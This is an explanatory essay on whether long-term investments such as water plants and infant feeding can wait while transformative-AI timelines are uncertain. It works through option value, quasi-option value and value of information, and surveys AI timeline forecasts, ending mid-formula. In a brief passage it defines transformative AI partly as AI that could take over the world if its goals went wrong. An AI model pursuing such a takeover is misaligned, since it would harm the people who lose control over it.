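# Which Long-Term Investments Can Wait While AI Timelines Are Uncertain, and Which Cannot

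## What it means for an investment to wait until AI timelines are clearer

A long-horizon investment is money spent now for benefits that come mostly ten or more years later, such as building a reservoir, funding basic research or putting children through school. Governments, charities and companies that make these investments have always had to guess what the world will be like when the benefits arrive. Artificial intelligence has made this harder because nobody knows when it will transform the economy or how far the change will go. If the change comes within a few years, some projects now under discussion will turn out to be unnecessary and others far cheaper. Planners therefore have a reason to wait until the timing is clearer. Waiting does little harm to some projects, but others will no longer be possible by then.

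A city with an old but sound water treatment plant could build a replacement now that would have lower power bills, need fewer repairs and serve for forty years. A programme in a poor country could give food supplements to one-year-olds so that they become healthier and better-paid adults. Both investments pay off over decades, and people who work on child nutrition make the comparison themselves. "Just as we need to invest in infrastructure, we need to invest in children," said Martorell, one of the researchers who ran a feeding trial in Guatemala, in the International Food Policy Research Institute's *Study First to Show Improving Nutrition in Early Childhood*. The comparison is fair as a claim about returns, but only the first investment can wait. The city can keep the old plant running for three more years and then build the same replacement, but by then today's one-year-olds will be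 four, and it will be too late to feed them at age one.

The Guatemalan trial is the main evidence that age matters so much. Between 1969 and 1977 researchers gave some children atole, a drink with protein, and others fresco, which had none, and a team traced them as adults in 2002–2004. Hoddinott, Maluccio and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of a nutrition intervention during early childhood on economic productivity*, found that men who had received atole from birth to age two earned $0.67 an hour more, a rise of 46% on the average wage. They found no such gain from atole after age three, and none for women at any age. The size of the effect is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from $0.16 to $1.17), and *Benefit-Cost Analysis of a Package of Early Childhood Interventions to Improve Nutrition*, a study of Haiti, found only two estimates of how escaping stunted growth affects lifetime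 productivity, both from this same group of Guatemalans. But the age cut-off matters more than the size of the effect in deciding whether the investment can wait. Naomi Martin reported for SciDev.Net that Hoddinott put the window "somewhere between 0 and 3 years of age".

### Transformative AI and AI timelines

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy later found that most newcomers misread this definition, perhaps because they had heard so much talk of a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticises the comparison as vague. Karnofsky gave examples, such as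 AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, but it is far from obvious when such advances would add up to an industrial revolution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, uses a much stricter definition, under which unaided machines can do every economically valuable task better than people and so could replace human labour altogether.

The philosopher Toby Ord sets the bar somewhere between these in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought. He counts AI as transformative once it is powerful enough that it could take over the world if its goals went wrong, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose that level because people mostly want their plans to produce results before AI reaches it, and because plans that mature afterwards are likely to be heavily disrupted. Those are the right reasons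 for an investor to draw a line, and the line doesn't have to be exact. Ord compares this to hikers climbing into a cloud, who were right to plan on the ground to rope themselves together even though they can't name the step at which they entered it. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution, for example by doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress.

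AI timelines are a person's or group's probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive. A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Ord's median is 2038, for example, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. Forecasters also differ widely from one another. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI better than a top-tenth professional at nearly all desk work, in 2050 if it arrives this century. These forecasts are for different milestones, and thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who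 quote timelines are often talking about different things.

### Exposure to AI

Whether a project can wait depends on what would be lost by starting later, and on when its benefit would arrive and whether that benefit would still be worth having if transformative AI came first. These are separate questions, and people often answer one and think they have answered both.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good, provides an example of the confusion. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* tests projects in global health and animal welfare by whether they are "robust to a future in which AI transforms economies, governance, and global systems". Projects that fail are unlikely to be the best use of resources. That is a sensible way to judge whether a project is worth doing, but it doesn't show whether the project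 can wait. Some projects that fail the test will be impossible to do later, and some that pass would lose nothing from a ten-year delay.

A project's exposure to AI is the share of its benefit that would disappear, or that people could get cheaply anyway, once transformative AI arrives. AI's arrival can change a project's value in three ways. AI may solve the problem itself. For example, a laboratory's fifteen-year search for a malaria drug loses most of its value if AI finds one in year six. AI may also end the conditions that made the project valuable, as when a college trains people for a trade that machines then take over (a catastrophe would do the same to nearly every project). Or AI may make the work more valuable. Rules that make it harder to buy the ingredients of a biological weapon do modest good while few people know how to build one, and much more if AI makes that knowledge widely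 available. A measure of exposure that counts only shrinking benefits will miss this last effect, so a planner has to look for it separately.

AI can affect the benefits of a single project differently, as the feeding programme shows. If machines do every job better than people, as in the strict definition above, the 46% wage gain is worth little. If AI only doubles the pace of science, most adults may still work for pay and the gain would still matter. Some of the other benefits do not depend on wages. *The economic consequences of selected maternal and early childhood nutrition interventions*, a review of research from 2000 to 2013, links the same drink to better intellectual functioning in both men and women and to lower risks of chronic disease. AI-driven medicine might reduce the risk of chronic disease cheaply. It seems unlikely to provide the same gain in intellectual functioning to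 an adult whose childhood is over, though nobody can rule that out.

Exposure affects the calculation through discounting. Economists give a benefit less value the later it arrives, partly because money available now can earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $100 due in twenty years is worth about $55 today. A project's net present value is the sum of its discounted benefits minus the sum of its discounted costs.

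The chance that AI arrives first takes off a further slice. Ord's example is a book, which he reckons needs about five years to have its effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have given it. Spread evenly, that is a loss of about 4.4% a year, more than many people would guess from the word "broad" and much less than the panic about short timelines might suggest. Ord's sum treats the book's value as wholly exposed. More generally, if a benefit *B* is due in *t* years, *r* is the discount rate, *p* is the probability that transformative AI arrives by then, and *e* is the exposed share, its expected value today is

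*B* × (1 − *e* × *p*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*

With half the benefit exposed and an even chance of arrival within twenty years, the $100 above falls from $55 to about $42.

Much depends on *e*. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, an essay for donors to global health and animal welfare, assumes that lasting benefits stop when AGI arrives, because by then everyone is either living in plenty or dead. It therefore recommends moving some money from "slow" interventions such as education, whose benefits arrive over many years, to "fast" ones such as pain relief. This reasoning is sound for benefits that do stop when AGI arrives, but it undervalues those that continue.

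### Cost of delay

The cost of delay is the share of a project's value lost by starting later, usually stated per year. Suppose, with invented figures, that the city's new plant would cost $100 million and save $5 million a year for forty years. At a 3% discount rate, the savings are worth about $115.6 million today, so the net present value is $15.6 million. If the old plant runs safely for another year and nothing else changes, the city gets the same costs and savings a year later, for a net value of $15.1 million today. The delay costs it under half a million dollars, or about 3% of the project's net value.

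A three-year delay in a feeding programme means that a child who is one this year will be four when it reaches her. According to the Guatemalan evidence, she will by then be past the age at which feeding affects adult wages.

Exposure and cost of delay can take any combination of values, as four projects show.

| | Low cost of delay | High cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Low exposure to AI** | Replacing a sound water plant. The city will need clean water whatever AI does, and the old plant can carry on. | Recording the last fluent speakers of a language. No machine can recover speech that nobody recorded. |
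| **High exposure to AI** | Transcribing a well-kept archive by hand. Software may soon do it for very little, and the papers will keep. | Feeding one-year-olds, if adult wages are the only benefit counted. Automation could wipe out the wage gain, but the feeding cannot happen later. |

The water plant's place in the top row is debatable. If AI made construction very cheap, the city could have had most of the benefit for a fraction of the price, and the plant would belong in the row below. It stays in the left-hand column either way.

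Confusing the two questions does the most harm in the bottom right-hand cell. A child aged one in 2026 might start work at eighteen, in 2043. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, so on his timelines it will more likely than not arrive before she starts work. Someone who counted only wages, and who expected AI to end them, could reasonably conclude that the programme is a poor investment, but not that it should wait. High exposure is a reason to do less of something, or none of it, but delaying it makes sense only if little is lost by waiting.

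### Deferrable and time-critical

A project is deferrable when its cost of delay is less than what the planner would gain by waiting to learn more, which economists call option value. It is time-critical when the cost of delay is greater. A project with a fairly high cost of delay can therefore be deferrable if the planner is about to learn something decisive, while even a low cost of delay makes a project time-critical if there is nothing to learn.

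One investment can be more urgent than another but less important. In the forum discussion of *Should we consider "urgency" as a factor of cause prioritization?* (jackchang110, 2023), one participant gave the example of a student with a quiz on Monday worth 10% of the grade and a test on Friday, on different material, worth 20%. If there are enough days after Monday to prepare for the test, the student should study for the quiz first, although it counts for half as much. Moving the quiz to Wednesday would remove the urgency, but the quiz would still be worth 10%.

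"Time-critical" also doesn't mean urgent in the everyday sense. Another participant noted that some people use "urgency" for the need to relieve pain. That is a real moral consideration, but it concerns how bad something is now, and time-critical work may attract little attention. Recording a language can be time-critical even though no one complains that it hasn't been done. The council may get letters about its old water plant every week, but replacing it can wait as long as it runs safely.

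An investment that cannot wait is most easily confused with a short-term one, because both involve a date that is close. A short-term investment brings its benefit soon, while one that cannot wait has to be started soon. Pain relief is short-term because it helps within hours. Feeding an infant has to start almost at once, although the benefit comes after about twenty years.

All these labels apply to a particular project at a particular date and price, not to whole causes. jackchang110 suggested that people could work on animal welfare in 500 years' time, unlike AI safety or the risk of engineered pandemics. Someone objected that anyone who watched the count of farmed animals rise for a few seconds would feel the urgency. Both treated animal welfare as a single block, but it includes some things that can wait, such as some research on what fish can feel, and others that cannot, such as a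 vote on a farming law next spring. The same is true of child nutrition. A programme that starts in 2030 will find plenty of one-year-olds to feed, but they will be different children from those it would have fed earlier. A planner who treats the whole programme as the project will see only a modest loss from a late start, because the schedule just moves back, and will overlook the children who missed the programme entirely. It is safer to label the smallest piece on which someone can decide separately, in this case one year's intake.

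Whether an investment can wait depends partly on when AI arrives. *Different strategies in AI safety pay off on different timescales* argues for concentrating on early arrival because, if timelines turn out long, the remaining work can be done later with little loss. The toy model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* also favors acting sooner when timelines are short. Its best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years if the median arrival is a century away, but 5% a year from the start if the timeline is a decade. These numbers rest on simplifications that the essay calls unrealistic, but the direction is plausible for work that must be finished before AI arrives. Shorter timelines make that work harder to postpone, but they make it easier to delay replacing a water plant.

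Price can change the answer just as quickly. If builders of the invented plant charge $105 million next year instead of $100 million, the net present value of starting a year late drops to about $10.3 million. The delay then costs a third of the project's value instead of 3%, even though the pumps are no older and the AI forecasts have not changed. A city that has postponed its plant based on last year's quotation needs to ask for a new quotation.

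## How the value of waiting and the value of information are calculated

To compare the cost of delay with the gain from learning, a planner needs to measure both in the same units. Economists therefore calculate what the project is worth under each plan, including deciding later, and choose the plan worth the most.

### A factory that is worth building next year

The best-known example comes from *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 textbook by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Siddiqui works through the calculation in *TIØ 1*, a set of university lecture slides on energy markets. A firm can pay $1,600 for a factory that will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal odds, and then stay there. The discount rate is 10%, and the firm cannot recover its money once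 it has built the factory.

If the firm builds now, it sells one widget immediately for $200 and expects an average of $200 a year afterwards, which is worth $2,000 today. Adding the first $200 and subtracting the $1,600 cost of building leaves a net present value of $600. Under the usual rule of accepting any project with a positive net present value, the firm should build.

But the firm could wait a year and build only if the price has risen. It would then pay the $1,600 a year from now, which is equivalent to $1,455 today, and take in $300 a year from widget sales from then on, which is worth $3,000 today. Its gain would be $1,545. If the price has fallen, the firm doesn't build and gains nothing. The average of the two outcomes is $773, which is $173 more than the firm would make by building now, even though it gives up the first year's sale.

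The $173 is what waiting saves the firm if the price falls, minus what it costs if the price rises, with each weighted by its 50% chance. If the price falls, a factory built today loses $400, so waiting saves $200 on average. If the price rises, building today is worth $55 more than waiting, so waiting costs $27 on average.

None of this depends on the firm disliking risk. Next year the factory will be worth $3,300 if the price has gone up and $1,100 if it has gone down. If the firm built today and agreed to sell eleven widgets next year at $200 each, it would lose $1,100 on the contract if the price rose and gain $1,100 if it fell, so it would have $2,200 either way. The contract would remove the risk, but building today would still be worth only $600. The firm gains from waiting because it can decide not to build if the price falls, and it gives up that choice by building today, even if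 it is insured against the price.

If the factory cost less than $1,283, the firm should build at once instead of waiting, because a fall in the price would then cost it less than $84 and the lost sale would matter more. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, used the same example with all the dollar figures halved and found that the firm should wait unless the chance of a price rise was at least 88%. Even a firm that is 80% sure the price will rise should therefore wait, though most managers probably would not.

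### Option value and quasi-option value

The option value of waiting is the expected value of being free to decide later, minus the expected value of committing now. If *W* is the value of holding off and then deciding with better information, and *N* is the value of committing now, then

option value = *W* − *N*

For the factory, this is $773 − $600 = $173. The planner should wait when it is positive and go ahead when it is negative.

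Environmental economists had defined a related quantity twenty years before the textbook appeared. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knew what the land would be worth if left alone. Michael Hanemann restated their idea in 1989. Quasi-option value is the extra value that future information gives to not taking an irreversible step now. If *B* is the value of holding off and then deciding without any new information, then

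quasi-option value = *W* − *B*

A firm that waited a year and learned nothing would still expect an average price of $200. It would build the factory then, and the project would be worth $545 today. The quasi-option value is therefore $773 − $545, or about $227.

The two quantities differ because they compare *W* with different things. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2005) corrected a published proof that they were the same. It split the option value into the value of new information (the quasi-option value) and the value of postponing for its own sake (*B* − *N*). For the factory, postponement alone is worth 545 − 600, or about −$55, and adding the $227 value of information gives an option value of $173.

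A positive quasi-option value doesn't mean that the planner should wait. It can never be negative, because someone who receives free information can always ignore it, and it is positive whenever the information might change what she does after holding off. But it leaves out what she gives up by holding off in the first place. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that the planner should go ahead now exactly when the net present value is greater than the quasi-option value plus what he calls the simple option value, the value of being able to start later without having learned anything. (When doing nothing is worth zero, the simple option value is *B*.)

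One of his examples is a project that costs 1 and pays back either 4 or 0 with equal odds, so starting now is worth 1. If a delay reduces all values to 60% of what they are today, starting later without learning the payoff is worth 0.6. Learning the payoff first, and starting only if it is 4, is worth 0.9. The difference of 0.3 is the quasi-option value, but the planner should still start now because 0.9 is less than 1. If the delay reduced values only to 90%, waiting to learn the payoff would be worth 1.35 and would be better than starting now.

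Even specialists have confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preserving land. The economist Freeman concluded that quasi-option value could be negative, but Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found that he had calculated the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They also pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed that planners should avoid irreversible steps. Arrow and Fisher wrote in the original article that an action's being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". Fisher and Hanemann suggested treating quasi-option value as a tax on development. A planner who uses only today's expected values will reach the right decision if she adds that tax to the cost of building.

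The tax can be large even when development looks much the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, imagined a planner deciding whether to develop a mountainous tract in Jalisco, Mexico, before a 1970s search found a wild perennial relative of corn there. They gave preservation a 25% chance of yielding any future benefit and development a 90% chance. Average future benefits were $3.1 billion for development and about $0.8 billion for preservation. The quasi-option value came to $328 million, so the planner should develop only if the current-period benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that. A planner who used only the averages would develop for any current-period advantage, however small. Fisher and Hanemann made up several of these figures, including the odds, so the example shows how to do the calculation, not what the land was worth.

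### A project that lasts until transformative AI arrives

The same method works when the unknown is the date of transformative AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project costs 100 and yields 8 at the end of each year until transformative AI arrives, then nothing, so its benefits are wholly exposed to AI. Transformative AI will arrive in either 5 or 40 years, with equal odds. The discount rate is 3%, and the investor cannot recover the 100 once it is spent.

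At a 3% discount rate, a yearly payment of 8 for *T* years is worth 8 × (1 − 1.03^−*T*) / 0.03 today. This comes to 36.6 for five years and 184.9 for forty. The average is 110.8, so investing now has a net present value of 10.8.

Now suppose the planner can wait three years and will know by then which date is right. If transformative AI is about to arrive, she keeps her money. If it is still 37 years away, she invests and receives 37 payments, which are then worth 177.3. Subtracting the cost leaves 77.3, or 70.8 in today's terms. The two dates are equally likely, so the expected value of waiting is 35.4.

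| Plan | AI in 5 years | AI in 40 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest now | −63.4 | 84.9 | 10.8 |
| Wait three years, learn the date, invest only if it is late | 0 | 70.8 | 35.4 |
| Wait three years, learn nothing, invest anyway | −77.5 | 70.8 | −3.4 |
| Learn the date today, invest only if it is late | 0 | 84.9 | 42.5 |

The option value of waiting is 35.4 − 10.8, or 24.6. If the planner waited and learned nothing, she would do better not to invest, because investing would lose 3.4 on average. *B* is therefore zero, and the quasi-option value is the full 35.4.

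A planner may not share the example's odds. Waiting is better as long as the chance of early arrival is above about 18%. Below that, late arrival is so likely that she can expect to lose more by delaying than she would gain from possibly avoiding a mistake. Toby Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years would narrowly favor waiting, although he spreads the other 80% over many dates, while the example puts it all at year forty.

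### The value of information

The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. It equals the value of the best plan with the information minus the value of the best plan without it. The planner who must decide today can get 10.8 on average by investing. If she could learn the date of transformative AI first, she would get 42.5 on average. Perfect information today is therefore worth 31.7 to her, because it would save her from a loss of 63.4 half the time.

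Information has no value if she would make the same choice without it. A forecast that picks the right date 55% of the time is worth nothing to her, because investing would have a small positive expected value even after a forecast of early arrival, so she would invest either way. A forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth about 16.9.

How much she should pay for the information also depends on whether she can wait. If she will learn the date for free in three years, she can already expect 35.4, so learning it today is worth only 7.1 more. An organisation that buys detailed forecasts of AI progress to time a project that could easily wait may be paying mostly to get the information sooner.

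Value of information and quasi-option value are easy to confuse because both measure the value of learning. Quasi-option value compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning, whether or not waiting is the planner's best choice without the information. Value of information uses her best choice without the information as the baseline, which in this example is to invest now for 10.8. Learning the date in three years therefore has a quasi-option value of 35.4 but a value of information of 24.6. Fisher and Hanemann showed that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, described quasi-option value as "bounded by" the value of information, meaning that the value of information is its lower limit, though a reader could easily take it to be the upper limit.

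Another difference is that people usually have to pay for information, whereas a planner who waits often learns things that other people would have found out anyway. For example, AI forecasts can improve whether or not a planner delays a water plant, but someone has to pay for a survey of the ground under the plant.

### Why only bad news matters

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the rule that a company should invest in an irreversible project if and only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the investment will turn out to be a mistake multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, investing now has a 50% chance of being a mistake that costs 63.4, so the expected loss is 31.7. Waiting three years costs 14.1 if AI is late and nothing if it is early, which averages 7.1. The planner should therefore wait, and the option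 value is the difference, 24.6.

The advantage of waiting over investing now does not depend on how good the good case is. If the late date is 100 years away instead of 40, the value of investing now rises from 10.8 to 44.7, but the value of waiting rises to 69.3, so the gap is still 24.6. Economists call this the bad-news principle, which holds that only the possible bad outcomes make waiting valuable.

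Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explained why the good news drops out of the calculation. A planner who invests now and one who waits for good news will both own the project once the good news has come, and will collect the same yields from then on. They differ only during the delay, when the one who waits misses the early yields but gets to pay the project's cost later. In the example, waiting gives up three payments, worth 22.6 in total today, and saves 8.5 by paying three years later, so the net cost of waiting is 14.1 whether the project runs for 40 years or 400.

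Siddiqui's slides show the same thing for the factory. If the price will rise by a fraction *u* with probability *q*, and otherwise fall by a fraction *d*, the firm should build now only if today's price is above

*P** = (*I* / 11) × (0.1 + (1 − *q*)) / (0.1 + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*))

where *I* is the cost of the factory and the 0.1 and the 11 come from the 10% discount rate. The size of the rise, *u*, doesn't appear in the formula. For a $1,600 factory with even odds, the firm should build at once only if widgets already sell for more than $249, assuming that the price might halve. If it might fall by three-quarters, the threshold goes up to $388.

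The bad case therefore deserves most of a planner's attention. If the early date in the example were 15 years away instead of 5, with the late date and the odds unchanged, the project would lose only 4.5 in the bad case. Investing now would be worth 40.2 and waiting still only 35.4, so she should invest at once, even though the quasi-option value would still be positive, at 9.3. Whether transformative AI will take thirty years or sixty makes no difference to this decision.

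Exposure matters for the same reason. Suppose AI's arrival would remove only half of the project's benefit, so that after an early arrival the project still yielded 4 a year until year forty. The project would then be worth 110.8 in the early case, more than it costs. The planner would invest whichever date was right, so learning the date would be worth nothing to her. Even if a project's value depends heavily on AI timelines, she may have no reason to wait for better forecasts.

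If the cost of building a factory halves next year, that is bad news for anyone who has already built one, because they have overpaid. In one version of the factory example in Siddiqui's slides, the widget price stays at $200 but the construction cost goes to either $800 or $2,400. Building now is still worth $600, but waiting is worth $636. A planner who expects AI to make construction cheaper has the same kind of reason to wait, and its strength depends on how much costs fall and how soon.

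Another mistake is to build the wrong version of something worthwhile. In one of Bernanke's examples, a group of energy exporters has formed a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors can choose equipment that uses a lot of energy or equipment that saves it. Either seems better than leaving their resources idle, but they can't later convert one into the other. Investment can therefore collapse until the cartel's future is clearer. A town choosing between a college for clerical workers and one for nurses could be in the same position over AI. It might be right to wait even if it is sure it wants a college.

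### When waiting loses

These calculations assume that in three years the project will still be available and just as valuable, and that the planner will know the date and still have the money. Any of these assumptions could be wrong.

If delay permanently lowers what a project yields each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once about 30% of the remaining benefit is lost, or roughly 11% for each year of delay. A project that would have yielded 8 a year would then yield about 5.6. The 30% is on top of the cost of paying later and missing three payments, which the calculation already includes.

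Pindyck worked out how the cost of delay affects the decision when a project's value moves up and down continuously and never settles. If a firm gives up a fraction *δ* of the project's value for each year it waits, the interest rate is *r*, and the value varies by a standard deviation of *σ* a year, then the firm should wait until the project is worth *β*/(*β* − 1) times its cost, where

*β* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √( [(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*² )

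With *r* and *δ* both at 4% and *σ* at 20%, the project has to be worth twice its cost before investing is justified. If waiting forgoes 10% of the project's value each year instead of 4%, the threshold falls to about 1.3 times its cost. As *δ* gets very large, the option to wait becomes worthless and the ordinary net-present-value rule is correct. News about AI often comes in jumps, so AI timelines probably don't behave like a price that moves a little every day. The direction in which the multiples move is therefore more useful here than their exact values.

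The value of waiting also depends on what the planner learns. Suppose she must decide in year three, using a signal that is sometimes wrong about the date. If the signal is right less than about 67% of the time, she would do better to invest at the start. This threshold depends on her having to decide in year three. If she could wait until year five, she would see whether transformative AI had arrived, and waiting would be worth 31.0 even without a signal. She would know the date by then only because the example has just two possible dates. In real forecasts the probability is spread over many years, and another year without transformative AI rules out only that year.

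The limits of 30% and 67% each assume that nothing else goes wrong. Investing now is worth 10.8. Waiting is worth 23.2 if the delay destroys 15% of the remaining benefit, and 20.6 if the signal is right 80% of the time. If both happen, waiting is worth 10.6, so two moderate problems that a planner might reasonably ignore individually can together make investing now the slightly better choice.

If a planner learns nothing by waiting, she only delays the project. For quasi-option value to enter a cost-benefit analysis, the OECD requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. People who argue for caution about AI often show that the future is uncertain and that a project is irreversible, but not that waiting would teach us more. Bernanke noted that uncertainty has no effect on the investment decision if it is unlikely to shrink soon. A planner who expects to be as unsure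 about AI in three years as she is today should decide now. How quickly forecasts are improving is an empirical question.

Learning can also come too late. In the example, the planner could wait as long as sixteen years to learn the date and still do slightly better than by investing now, because in the late case the project would have plenty of time left to run. For a child who is one this year, the feeding programme is a now-or-never choice, so the ordinary net-present-value rule is the right one. If the project in the example could not be delayed either, it would go ahead under that rule, since its net present value is 10.8.

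In other cases, the opportunity to invest may disappear. Pindyck mentions a patent or mineral lease that is about to expire, and a market with room for only one firm, which a competitor may enter first. If the opportunity might disappear during the three years, the planner should multiply the 35.4 by the probability that it survives. Waiting is better unless the risk of losing the opportunity is above about 70%. That is much higher than the 30% limit on damage to the project, because a planner who loses the opportunity keeps her 100, while one who invests in a damaged project still pays full price.

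The same arithmetic applies to the money. If there is a risk that somebody will spend the reserved 100 on something worthless before year three, waiting is better until that risk reaches about 70%, or roughly a third for each year. That margin is probably generous for a private foundation with its own endowment. But a ministry whose unspent budget goes back to the treasury every March may be almost certain to lose the money, and it should treat its project as now or never even if the project itself could wait for decades. If the money sits in an account that pays no interest, the loss is much smaller, and waiting is still worth 26.9.

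Some things can be learned only by starting. Fisher and Hanemann gave the example of oil off the coast of California. Nobody can be sure that the rock holds oil in commercial quantities until somebody drills exploratory wells, so the possibility of learning is a reason to do some development now rather than wait. They thought this was unusual in conservation, where the main unknown is often the value of undeveloped land, which biologists can study without anyone building on it. A city will likewise learn no more about the date of transformative AI by building a water plant than by leaving the site empty. But AI is rarely the only thing a planner is unsure about. She can find out whether a feeding programme will reach the right children in a particular district only by running one there, so a small trial may be worth starting now even if the AI forecasts are a good reason to put off the rest.

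## How quickly uncertainty about AI timelines resolves, and which signals could trigger a change of plan

The planner in the worked example waited three years and then knew exactly when transformative AI would arrive. A real planner will have only forecasters' updated probabilities, and whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much those probabilities change before she has to decide.

Forecasters' central estimates now differ by more than twenty years. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the project gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. thezvi thought such dates a little early and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. The latest dates come from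 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). Toby Ord and Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, fall in between.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | 2027 |
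| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord | 2026 | AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world | 2038 |
| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional at nearly all desk work | 2047, if this century |
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if this century |

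Some of the gap comes from the different milestones, and the Institute's panel also answered six months before the evidence that changed Lifland and colleagues' forecasts came out. The AI Futures Project decided in August that its dates would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a planner who thinks governments or companies may slow it down has to move those dates later.

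Each forecaster is also very unsure. Ord's essay for Forethought gives his own range of 3 to 100 years. It also includes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for AI as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2050.

### What revisions show about learning

The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, shows how much forecasters should expect to learn. Variance measures how spread out someone's probabilities are. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. If *T* is the date of arrival, then

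Var(*T*) = E[Var(*T* | news)] + Var(E[*T* | news])

A forecaster's uncertainty today, measured as variance, equals the variance she expects to have left after hearing the news plus the variance of her updated mean date. The expected fall in her uncertainty is therefore the variance of her revisions to the mean date.

Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation for the date AI will arrive is ten years, and she expects the coming year's news to move her mean date by about three years in either direction. Her variance will fall on average from 100 to 91, and her standard deviation from 10 years to about 9.5. To halve the standard deviation in a year, she would have to expect revisions of almost nine years. Forecasters can therefore change their dates by years at a time without becoming much less uncertain about when AI will arrive.

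The formula also works for the probability that AI arrives by a set date, which is often what a planner needs. If that probability is *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). A forecaster at 50% who expects to move to either 70% or 30% in three years would remove 16% of her variance. In the worked example, where a signal had to be right about 67% of the time to justify waiting, the planner needed to remove only about 11%, but had to do so within three years.

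The law assumes a calibrated forecaster, meaning that things she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. She can't predict which way her forecast will move next, because if she could, she would already have changed it. Real forecasts have sometimes moved in one direction for years. Ord cites a chart in which the average Metaculus forecast of the time until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. That could be the result of a series of surprises, or forecasters could have been slow to take in what they already knew.

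Recent forecasts have moved in both directions. Metaculus's date for weakly general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. But in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.) AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had kept up a fast trend on coding tests and that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed Kokotajlo. Both forecasters moved their dates only slightly in August. By November Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had gone from about 2030 to 2027.

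The largest cause of the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive distribution had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The surprise could be bad luck, but it would also be expected if the distribution had been too narrow. In that case, the revision partly corrects a mistake in the model and overstates how much the forecasters have learned about the world.

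Forecasters sometimes revise their timelines without new evidence, so a planner who measures learning by how often forecasts change would overestimate it. In the LessWrong discussion of *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster gave his position relative to Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then took it back after looking at his numbers again, conceding that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

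When a reader asked whether data from 2026 should reduce the uncertainty in the forecast, one of the modellers at the AI Futures Project replied that "in expectation it should go down or else we're messing something up", but that it could easily go up. If timelines start to look longer, the remaining probability spreads over more years, partly because in the model, computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years.

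### What a year without transformative AI teaches

Each year in which transformative AI doesn't arrive is also evidence, and how much it teaches depends on the shape of the forecast. Suppose that AI cannot arrive for three years, that the median wait is seven years, and that the chances then tail off slowly, in what statisticians call a Pareto distribution. For any *t* above 3, the probability that AI still hasn't arrived after *t* years is

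(3 / *t*)^*α*, where *α* = ln 2 / ln(7/3) ≈ 0.82

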